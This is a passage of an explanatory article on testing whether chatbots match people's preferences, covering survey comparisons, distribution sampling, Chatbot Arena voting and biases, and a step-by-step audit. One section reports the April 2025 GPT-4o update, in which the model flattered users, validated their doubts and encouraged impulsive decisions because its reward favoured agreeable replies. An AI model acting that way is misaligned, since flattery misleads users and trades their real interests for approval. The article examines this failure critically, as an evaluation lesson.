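Noise could also account for some of the spread among people. Each participant saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, or about seven on each if they were evenly divided. Excluding the Llama choices leaves about three per dimension for an American and between four and five for an Indian. Suppose everyone picked at random among the other three answers, and the cut-offs were at the midpoint of each scale. With three choices per dimension, about 40% of people would still clear both cut-offs. The real cut-offs may be elsewhere, and people surely didn't all pick at random, but we can't tell from the 41% how much of the spread reflects lasting differences in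 taste and how much is luck over a handful of choices. Scoring each person separately on two halves of their prompts would help, because lasting tastes would show up in both.

Another problem is that a model's mildly secular answer could score the same as a strongly secular one. A person scored 1 by choosing an answer from the far end of a dimension, but a model's answer scored 1 if the judge placed it even slightly further along than the balanced answer, and the judge's rules made ties very rare. The judge's mistakes probably don't explain why the models ended up on the same side, since errors equally common in both directions would have pulled their scores towards the middle. But the judge's accuracy was measured on answers the researchers had selected for being clearly distinct, and it may have been less accurate on ordinary ones.

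### What hand-picked answers leave out

Choosing the options by hand guarantees that people can express a preference for either end of a dimension, but limits them to what the researchers thought of. Someone who wanted a joke, a longer explanation or a question in return had no way to say so. Participants may also have picked an answer for its tone or usefulness without noticing its values. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that people judged prompts they hadn't written and might apply different criteria to their own.

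In an earlier exercise, they had looked for missing values by letting about 200 people in each country write their own answer if none of the options suited them. The two dimensions stood out in that exercise, which is some reassurance. But a developer could match people's scores on both dimensions and still give them poor advice about stage fright. The researchers say that the dimensions don't capture all the differences in what people prefer, and present the study as a minimum that preference records should meet.

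### Values missing from candidate sets

Ordinary preference records fall short of that minimum because the candidate answers are too similar. They are usually sampled independently from one or more models. Averaged across models, only 15% of four-answer sets sampled from a single model for the 60 everyday prompts contained a traditional answer, and 30% contained a survival answer. Most sets therefore gave people no chance to choose either kind of answer.

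Zhang and colleagues instead asked a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", without naming any values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because each answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets of four with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose to 53%.

To test whether this affected tuning, they built three sets of preference records for the same prompts, taken from PRISM. The first used four independent answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the second used PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and the third used varied answers from Llama alone. GPT-4o played a rater who always preferred one value, such as tradition. The researchers tuned models on GPT-4o's choices, then had it compare the tuned models' answers with those of the untuned models. The table shows the tuned model's win rate when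 Llama 3.3 70B was tuned with DPO, where 50% means no improvement.

| Value the simulated rater wanted | Independent answers, one model | Independent answers, 21 models | Varied answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |

Varied answers gave the highest win rate in 31 of 32 cases across four tuning methods, two models and four values. In the exception, a smaller Llama model with ten examples in its prompt moved away from survival values with examples from either Llama-written set.

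So using more models was a poor substitute for asking one model for variety. The same judge made the choices and marked the results, so a consistent mistake by the judge wouldn't undermine that comparison. The experiment doesn't show that tuning on varied answers makes a chatbot fit real people better, because it used no real person's choices. Zhang and colleagues describe their positive result as weaker than their negative one for a similar reason, since they tested only the two dimensions.

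The Community Alignment dataset should allow better tests. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, who chose among varied answers. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so we can estimate a separate distribution for each of those prompts. Ten people give only a rough estimate, though. If only ten people chose a drink, their shares would typically be 0.17 away from the population's. The dataset is therefore more useful for tests that pool many prompts than for judging a model on any one. The people also aren't nationally representative, since all of them needed some English and most had at least a degree.

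### Opinion surveys as the comparison

Recruiting thousands of people to judge chatbot answers is expensive, so most researchers have compared models with existing surveys. OpinionQA (Santurkar et al., 2023) established this approach with 1,498 questions from Pew surveys. It used the Wasserstein distance to compare nine models' answers with those of American demographic groups. GlobalOpinionQA (Durmus et al., 2023) extended the comparison to other countries.

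In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (September 2026), Czolgowski and Iyasele followed the same approach. They tested three open models, one each from the United States, Poland and China, on a single World Values Survey question, which asks people to rate the importance of God in their lives from 1 to 10. They described 63 kinds of person by country, sex, age and education, and had each model answer 100 times as each kind. Poland wasn't in the survey round they used, so they used Slovakia instead. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance on a scale from 0 to 1.

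| Model | Chinese respondents | Slovak respondents | US respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B (Poland) | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
| Gemma 3 12B (United States) | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| Qwen3 4B (China) | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |

No model did best on respondents from its home country, and the Chinese model did worst on Chinese respondents. It kept giving high ratings, although 52% of Chinese respondents had answered 1.

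The low distances for China are less impressive than they look. The average Chinese answer was 2.8, so a program that always answered 1 would be off by 1.8 steps on average, or 0.20 after dividing by nine. That is about as close as Gemma came, which answered 7 for almost everyone. Czolgowski and Iyasele similarly point out that a concentrated set of human answers is easier to match than a spread-out one. Such tests should report the score of the best constant answer alongside the models' scores.

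The human data are noisier for small groups. Some of the 63 descriptions matched only about ten survey respondents, and for these the 95% confidence interval on the distance was about 0.30 wide, as large as many of the distances. For groups of more than 300 respondents, the interval was less than 0.05 wide.

Czolgowski and Iyasele also tried to correct the errors. They took the five groups of people for whom Bielik did worst, all American, and trained it on the most common answers such people gave to questions on other subjects. The distance for those five groups fell by 16.8%. But the five groups for whom the model did worst were now all older Chinese people, so an average over everyone would have hidden much of the change. One question about religion also isn't enough to judge how well a model represents a culture.

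A model that reproduced every survey perfectly might still not give people the answers they want from a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues note that it is unclear how the attitudes recorded in surveys translate into preferences between particular replies. Someone who rates the importance of God at 10 may want purely practical advice about stage fright, and someone with firm views on abortion may prefer a reply that sets out both sides.

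The study's own results give a reason to doubt that national survey averages predict which answers people prefer. In the World Values Survey, the two dimensions explain much of the difference between countries. In people's choices among answers to everyday prompts, the same dimensions explained large differences within each country but not between countries. A developer who used national survey averages to adapt a chatbot for Brazil and France would have adjusted for a difference that didn't appear in what Brazilians and French people chose.

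The model's side of the comparison is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the values models express in surveys often differ from those in their free-form answers. When a tester asks a model to answer as an older Slovak woman, the result measures how well the model can imitate her, not what it would tell her if she asked for help. Survey tests are a sensible check on a model that will simulate respondents, but they measure only indirectly what users want from a chatbot and how it would respond to them.

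### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

A model's answers can differ from a population's choices because the model estimates those choices incorrectly, or because it doesn't answer in the proportions it estimates. A tester can tell which by asking the model for the proportions directly. If the drink chatbot estimates that its users would split 60/30/10, its estimate is wrong. If it correctly estimates 40/40/20 but still suggests coffee 63% of the time, giving it more information about users won't help.

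*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, July 2026) made this comparison with GPT-4o on 100 OpinionQA questions. In one version, the model answered each question as 100 different people, described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. In the other, it estimated in a single response the percentage of the public that would choose each option. The average TV distance from Pew's results was 0.46 for the simulated people and 0.22 for the estimates. With 100 answers to a five-option question, the noise floor is at most about 0.08, so noise can't explain the difference.

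The simulated people's answers hardly varied. When the researchers put the same question to the same simulated person 50 times, 57% of the combinations produced an identical answer every time. Thousands of real people fit each simulated person's description, and they disagree, though any one of them might well repeat an answer. Choosing simulated people to match Pew's actual respondents didn't help, with a distance of 0.48. Even on the 25 questions the model described worst, describing was more accurate than sampling, with a distance of 0.34 compared with 0.49.

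Simpler tasks gave the same result. When told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, GPT-4o answered A in all 200 attempts, though it could give the split correctly when asked. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of attempts, and when told not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52%. In all three families of smaller open models that Jang and colleagues compared, the tuned version was worse on average than the pretrained one. "Cannot" in the title is slightly too strong, since the tuned Llama 3.1 8B came within 0.02 of a 70/30 split, though that model failed most of the other tasks.

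When the researchers randomly varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and where in the prompt the description appeared, the distance fell from 0.46 to 0.36. A tester who uses one fixed wording may therefore find less variety than users would, because users phrase their requests in different ways. The best solution is to sample wordings that users actually type.

For a short list of options, a developer can easily avoid the problem by having the model state the shares and an ordinary program draw from them. That doesn't work for stories, because nobody can list the options first. Arabi and colleagues tried in September 2026 to fix the problem through training. The obvious approach, rewarding a whole group of answers to the same prompt for being close to the target, fails with the training method they used. That method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's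 reward, so if every answer gets the same reward, the results are all zero and the model learns nothing.

They therefore reward each answer according to how rare it is among the others. If q(y) is the target share of answer y, and the other answers in the group include y with frequency f(y), the reward is

$$2\,(q(y) - f(y))$$

Suppose the chatbot gives 21 answers, of which 13 are coffee, 5 tea and 3 water, and the target is 40% coffee, 40% tea and 20% water. For each coffee answer, 12 of the other 20 are coffee, so the reward is 2 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.4. Each tea answer earns 0.4 and each water answer 0.2. Training then makes coffee less likely and the other drinks more likely. The average reward for each drink approaches zero as the shares approach the target.

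Before training, a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, assigned a probability of 0.678 to heads for a coin that was supposed to land heads with probability 0.005. Training reduced this to 0.041, still about eight times the target. On kinds of distribution that the model hadn't seen in training, its median excess TV fell to 0.38. Larger models without this training did no better than the small one had before it, and the best method that needed no training removed only 19% of the error. Training helps, but 0.38 is still a large distance. Developers also have to find out what users prefer before they can train a model to match it.

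### Variety without a match

Some tests skip the distances and ask only whether a model is as varied as people are. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, start from the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical, which is the sum of the squared shares:

$$C(p) = \sum_y p(y)^2$$

Dividing 1 by this number gives the effective number of choices. For ten equally common answers it is ten. For the drink users, C is 0.36, so they have about 2.8 effective choices. For the tuned chatbot, C is 0.50, which gives 2.0. The ratio of effective choices is

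$$R = \frac{C(\text{model})}{C(\text{people})} = \frac{\text{people's effective choices}}{\text{model's effective choices}}$$

Here R is 1.4. A value of 2 means the model offers half as many effective choices as people make, and a value below 1 means its answers are more varied than theirs. For longer texts, Skobelev and colleagues measure how similar two answers are instead of checking for exact repetition, so the result depends on which similarity measure the tester picks.

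The study compared four small models with people's answers to three large surveys and with programmers' solutions to coding problems. On the surveys, three of the four models had a median R between 1.6 and 2.9 before fine-tuning. On the coding problems, R ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were too repetitive and others too varied. Training on more human answers moved R towards 1 from both directions. Making a model more varied can therefore be a mistake, since some models already vary more than the people they are supposed to resemble.

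R depends only on how evenly the answers are spread, not on which answers they are, so it can be 1 even when the chatbot's answers don't match its users' choices. A chatbot that suggested coffee 20% of the time, tea 40% and water 40% would have as many effective choices as its users, but its TV distance from them would be 0.20, no better than copying the data.

In the other direction, Skobelev and colleagues prove that C for the model and C for people can differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence from people's distribution to the model's. For users and a chatbot that copies its data, C differs by 0.10 and the limit is 0.30. A model whose distribution is close to people's must therefore be about as varied as they are. This makes R a useful early warning, because a tester who finds it far from 1 knows that the distributions differ before sorting the answers into types. If R is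 close to 1, the tester still has to compare the shares.

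## Testing with people who use the model

Live tests record how people respond to a model they are actually using, so they add real prompts, real stakes and consequences over time. Someone who picks a drink in a survey doesn't have to drink it, but someone who asks a chatbot for a suggestion may follow it and complain the next day that the coffee kept them awake. Live tests also mix together causes that a survey can keep apart. If a new version of the drink chatbot gets more thumbs-up, its suggestions may be better, its replies may be longer or load faster, or people who disliked the chatbot may have stopped using it.

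### How votes become a ranking

On Chatbot Arena, the best-known public voting site, a visitor types a prompt and reads answers from two models without knowing their names. The visitor then votes for one answer, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes to give each chatbot a score. Developers use the same method to train reward models, which score single answers instead of whole chatbots. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, a 100-point lead means a chatbot should win 64% of the time.

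A high rank doesn't imply a small preference gap. Suppose one chatbot always suggests coffee and another matches users' first choices of 40% coffee, 40% tea and 20% water. Each user votes for a chatbot if it alone suggests their favourite:

- The coffee-only chatbot wins 24% of the votes.
- The matching chatbot wins 20%.
- Another 16% are ties, because both chatbots suggest coffee to someone who wants it.
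- The remaining 40% are "both are bad", because neither suggests what the user wants.

The chatbot that only suggests coffee ranks higher, although its total variation distance from users' choices is 0.60 and its rival's is 0. Each voter sees only one answer from each chatbot, so no voter can tell that one of them always suggests coffee. The "both are bad" votes are the best evidence of what users are missing, but analysts often drop them, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) does with Arena data.

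Small differences in rank also mean little. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) finds that removing 0.003% of the votes can change the order. Its method looks for the most influential votes, and removing the same number of votes at random would rarely matter, but the result is a good reason to treat adjacent models near the top as tied.

To find out whether a new version beats the old one, a developer should compare them directly instead of subtracting their scores. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley-Terry scores implied. They attribute this to people comparing near-copies on the few details that differ. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

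### Who votes

Arena's voters choose to visit the site and write their own prompts, so its rankings reflect those visitors' preferences on those prompts. Because nobody records the voters' age or politics, the rankings cannot be reweighted with census data to represent the general public.

Petrova and colleagues tried to fix this with HUMAINE, their census-weighted project. Participants chose a topic and held a conversation of at least three turns with two anonymous models at once, then picked a winner or declared a tie. The researchers ranked 28 models this way. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it came second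 in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

A shift of 2.8 places may reflect only a small difference in taste, because many of the lower-ranked models had scores too close to separate. Gemini 2.5 Pro also came first overall with 95.6% probability, so the groups didn't disagree about everything. The researchers work for Prolific, which recruited the participants and sells that service, so they have an interest in concluding that representative samples matter. They have published the data for anyone to check.

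Chance affects results more when groups are smaller. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) splits HUMAINE votes on 15 models by ethnic group, and the smallest group cast 1,392 votes, or about 13 for each of the 105 possible pairs of models. If 60% of a group prefer one model, most of the 13 votes will still go to the other model 23% of the time.

The same problem arises when overall rankings are applied to individuals. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) calculated a separate ranking for each of 115 Arena users who had voted at least 25 times. The average rank correlation with the overall ranking was 0.43 with Elo ratings, which change slightly after each vote, and 0.04 with Bradley-Terry scores. The paper concludes that overall rankings are a poor guide for most people.

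The gap between 0.43 and 0.04 suggests to me that much of the disagreement is noise. Both figures come from the same people's votes, and with an average of 59 prompts per person spread over 20 models, each person saw each model only about six times. A Bradley-Terry score can become extreme when a model wins or loses all of its few comparisons, while one vote can move an Elo rating by at most 32 points in this study. Splitting each person's votes in half and comparing the two rankings would show how much of the disagreement reflects lasting differences in taste.

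### Correcting for length and style

Voters may prefer an answer because it is longer or better formatted. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, estimated this effect by adding a style term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z)}}$$

Here β is a chatbot's score, z is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is how strongly that difference affects votes. For length, z is the difference in tokens divided by the total. A 300-token answer against a 100-token one gives z = 200/400 = 0.5. If γ were 1, the longer answer would win 62% of the votes even if the two chatbots were otherwise equal. The original formula would give the chatbot with longer answers a higher score, but the corrected one would give both the same score.

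The full version also counts headers, bold text and lists, though these mattered far less than length. When the researchers applied it to the models of 2024, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

The correction can remove too much. A longer answer may be longer because it explains something useful, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't separate this from a taste for length. Separating the two would require showing voters long and short versions of the same content at random. A taste for length is also a real preference, so an assessor who wants to know which chatbot people would choose should use the uncorrected votes. The correction is needed to judge whose content is better.

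Rankings based on user votes correct for a growing number of influences. Arena has since added corrections for emoji and emotional tone, which Chen, Chiang and colleagues suspected of influencing votes as much as layout does (*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*). The data company Scale AI collects votes inside an ordinary chat product, where the interface nudges users to continue with the model they preferred. Its ranking also adjusts for loading time, according to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*.

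### Companies that optimise for the ranking

A ranking becomes less informative when companies can choose which results to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report that Arena let some companies test many unreleased models in private and withhold the scores they didn't like. They counted 27 models that Meta tested privately in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

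Picking the best of many scores inflates the winner's score even if the models are identical. If 27 equally good models each have a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average, enough to predict a 53% win rate against an equal opponent. Collecting new votes on the chosen model would remove this advantage if the site discarded the earlier ones.

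Companies can also train on the votes. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0 to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test drawn from Arena's prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. A company that trains on this data may learn the preferences of Arena's visitors but not those of its own users.

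Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, and they say their study grew out of that experience. Their interest in the result is a reason to want independent confirmation of how Arena treated different companies, though it doesn't affect the arithmetic of picking the best score.

### Voters who become harder to please

Votes can change because voters change, even when the models stay the same and the companies are honest. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that never changed between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that people judged often in both years, that share rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024. But among votes for one model or the other,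 the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.

In the researchers' simple model, a voter rejects both answers when the better one falls below a personal threshold, and the threshold rises as people get used to better AI. The share of votes rejecting both answers rose by 1.90 points a month even when the researchers followed the same voters over time, so changes in who votes can't explain the whole rise. However, they identified voters by network address, which several people may share. Harder prompts are another possible explanation. The rise remained after controls for language, topic and difficulty, but the data contained no prompt text for a closer check.

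Over the whole site, the better models and the rising standards nearly cancelled out. The average model of August 2024 would have beaten the average model of May 2023 about 78% of the time, but the share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end. A company that tracked only this share would have thought its models weren't improving.

Testers can correct for voters becoming harsher by keeping an old model in the test. Chen and colleagues used votes on other unchanged models to estimate how much harsher voters became each month. Subtracting that estimate reduced the average monthly rise from 1.40 points to 0.19.

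### Predicting preferences from benchmarks

Collecting votes on every new model is slow. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, tested whether existing benchmarks, which are sets of questions with automatic marking, could predict preferences instead. A benchmark usually counts every question equally, but their method learns a weight for each one:

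1. Record how well many models do on each question.
2. Obtain a ranking of the same models by preference.
3. Adjust the weights until preferred models get higher weighted totals.
4. Use those weights to rank models that played no part in the first three steps.

A model's total is s = Σ w_m x_m, where x_m is its result on question m and w_m is that question's weight. Training the weights uses the same loss as training a reward model, with these totals as the scores. Suppose one model is good at mathematics and another at everyday advice, and they tie when every question counts equally. If people prefer the second model, training raises the weights of the questions that only the second answers correctly.

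The researchers used results from more than 4,000 models on about 21,000 questions. In the hardest test, they learned the weights from models with fewer than 70 billion parameters and then ranked larger ones. The table shows the rank correlation with the target ranking.

| Target ranking | All questions equal | Best single task | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, according to ArmoRM | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
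| Helpfulness, according to GPT2 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Honesty, according to ArmoRM | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Honesty, according to DPA | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

These are large improvements for models that the method had never seen, except in the second row, where it barely beat the best single task. But the scores for each model's answers to 541 instruction-following prompts came from reward models (ArmoRM, GPT2 and DPA), not from live users' choices. Two reward models that were both described as measuring helpfulness also gave very different results, so a developer needs to know which of them, if either, matches the preferences of the chatbot's users.

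The method also requires a lot of data. Gutierrez and colleagues needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions for their best results. About 20 models could have been enough, but the researchers could identify the right 20 only after seeing the answers. A developer who already had reliable user rankings of 1,000 models would have little need for a substitute, so the method would be most useful if someone found a way to pick the 20 in advance.

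### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A developer with a product can run an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the current version or a new one and compares the groups. Because the assignment is random, the groups should have similar tastes and prompts. If one group gives more thumbs-up, the difference between the versions is probably the reason. But the developer can't tell from the test whether the thumbs-up went to better answers or more flattering ones.

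OpenAI ran such a test before it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on the Monday. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what each source of evidence had indicated:

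- **Thumbs-up and thumbs-down.** The update added a reward based on this feedback. OpenAI says the signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but that it can favour agreeable replies.
- **Offline tests.** These cover things such as mathematics, coding and personality, using fixed sets of prompts. The results generally looked good, but no test used to approve releases measured flattery.
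- **The A/B test.** The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.
- **Expert testers.** Some said that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported flattery.

OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test may well have measured immediate approval correctly, and its result is what we would expect from Cheng and colleagues' experiments, in which people preferred replies that endorsed their behaviour. OpenAI's mistake was to treat that approval as sufficient evidence that the update was good for users.

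OpenAI's early explanation is that several changes, including the new reward and changes to memory, each looked helpful alone but together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Suppose, for example, that the main reward scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering reply 2 points higher. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and user feedback has 20%, the honest reply leads by 0.4 points. If the weights shift to 60% and 40% and the scores stay the same, the flattering reply leads by 0.2.

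OpenAI published no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up reward contributed. Its account of the release decision is more persuasive, because the company admits that it put favourable numbers ahead of the testers' doubts. OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to let problems with behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates before release. Its earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

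### What earns votes on question sites

Public question sites offer a much larger record of how people respond to answers. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu (a Chinese site), Quora and Reddit. They ranked each answer by votes only among answers to the same question, because answers to popular questions get more votes. They sorted the answers into four levels of engagement and asked language models to write an answer for each level.

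A language model scored every answer on logic (claims and evidence), affect (emotional appeal) and expression (memorable wording). Its scores agreed closely with people's on a sample of 100 questions. When the goal was more engagement, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations. On the real sites, answers with more explicit logic did slightly worse, and successful answers tended to be more emotional and vividly written.

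The researchers also trained a program on the models' answers to predict an answer's engagement level from these scores. Its predictions for other model-written answers had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the target levels. For real answers, the correlation was −0.07, no better than guessing. The models' answers varied consistently with the target engagement level, but not in ways that matched what engages people on these sites.

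Zhang and colleagues treat votes as signs of engagement, not as direct measurements of preference, so it doesn't follow from the votes that chatbots should argue less and emote more. Their own experiment supports the distinction. They showed 100 people pairs of answers, one an ordinary AI answer and the other a real answer from the sites, and asked which they would like or endorse. People chose the AI answer in 60% of the comparisons, although they judged it the more human-sounding of the two in only 7%.

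The researchers then had a model remove excess explanation from the AI answers. This moved their scores about halfway towards those of real answers and raised the win rate to 67%, but the margins of error overlap, so the rewriting may not have helped. A reader might upvote a funny story about a terrible espresso but want a plain suggestion when thirsty, so a developer who tuned the drink chatbot on upvotes would be training it to tell stories instead of suggesting drinks.

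### Asking again when the outcome is known

None of these records includes what people think after they have acted on an answer. To find out, a developer can randomly assign users to two versions of a chatbot, ask for a rating straight away, and ask the same people again once they know how things turned out. Suppose one version suggests coffee to people who ask in the evening and the other suggests tea:

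| Suggestion | Satisfied on reading it | Satisfied the next morning |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 80% | 45% |
| Tea | 70% | 65% |

Coffee does better in the immediate ratings and tea does better in the later ones. If the developer wants both to please people and to help them sleep, the later ratings are the better guide.

Many users won't answer the second time. Suppose 60% of dissatisfied users reply the next morning but only 30% of satisfied ones do. The developer will then record 29% satisfaction for coffee and 48% for tea. Both figures are far too low, but tea still comes out ahead because the same bias affects both groups. The comparison could fail if one version makes people more likely to stop using the chatbot, since the most disappointed users might never see the question.

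Later judgements are also flawed. People forget what they asked for, defend choices they have already made, and blame good advice for results caused by bad luck. Random assignment corrects for luck, which should affect both groups equally, but it does not correct for a chatbot that persuades people they were right.

Waiting for the outcome is impractical for advice about careers or pensions, because it may take years. A developer could instead have a language model describe a likely outcome, then show raters that description before they judge the advice. This would be quick, but the ratings would only be as good as the predictions, so the developer should first check the method on questions whose outcomes are known within days. OpenAI didn't say how it would measure long-term satisfaction, and its post gives no results.

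### An audit, step by step

A developer can combine these methods with the two-distance test from the previous section:

1. **Name the population.** Decide whether the claim concerns present users, likely future users or everyone affected, and list the groups whose results must be reported separately.
2. **Sample its prompts.** Draw them from real requests in proportion to how often people make them, with users' permission. If the population includes people who don't use the chatbot, ask them what they would want help with.
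3. **Collect choices with a "none of these" option.** Show the answers in random order, and let anyone who rejects them all write what they wanted. Repeat some questions later to see how stable the choices are.
4. **Measure both distances.** Compare the chatbot's answers with people's choices and with the training data, and report the noise floor for each distance.
5. **Reweight.** Adjust the sample to match the population, recalculate the distance from people's choices, and give the result for each group as well as the average.
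6. **Follow up later.** Ask the same people again when they know the outcome. Include an old, unchanged version of the chatbot in every round, so that rising standards don't look like a decline in quality.

The third step can change the result considerably. Suppose 15% of users want juice, which isn't on the list, and the rest split 40/40/20 as before. With a "none of these" option, the recorded choices are 34% coffee, 34% tea, 17% water and 15% none. A chatbot that copies its data is now off by 26 answers in 100 instead of 20. One that answers 40/40/20 is off by 15, which is the lowest possible error for a chatbot that never suggests juice.

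For the sixth step, suppose the share of people who choose "none of these" rises in a year from 15% to 20% for the current chatbot and from 15% to 22% for the unchanged version. The current chatbot has then improved relative to the unchanged one.

Several causes can produce the same pattern of results, so the developer should run a further check before trying to fix anything.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Further check |
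|---|---|---|
| Close to the data, far from users' choices | The training data still shape the answers | See whether the pretrained model has the same split |
| One answer dominates, though neither the data nor users favour it so strongly | Tuning or a low temperature has narrowed the output | Sample again at a temperature of 1 |
| Close to users overall, far from individual groups | Errors that cancel in the average | Collect more choices from each group |
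| Close to paid raters' choices, far from users' | Unrepresentative raters, or guidelines that replaced their tastes | Give users and raters the same comparisons without guidelines |
| Many people choose "none of these" | The candidate set lacks what they want | Read the answers they wrote themselves |
| High ratings at first, low ratings later | Flattery, or advice that works out badly | Ask what people did and what happened |
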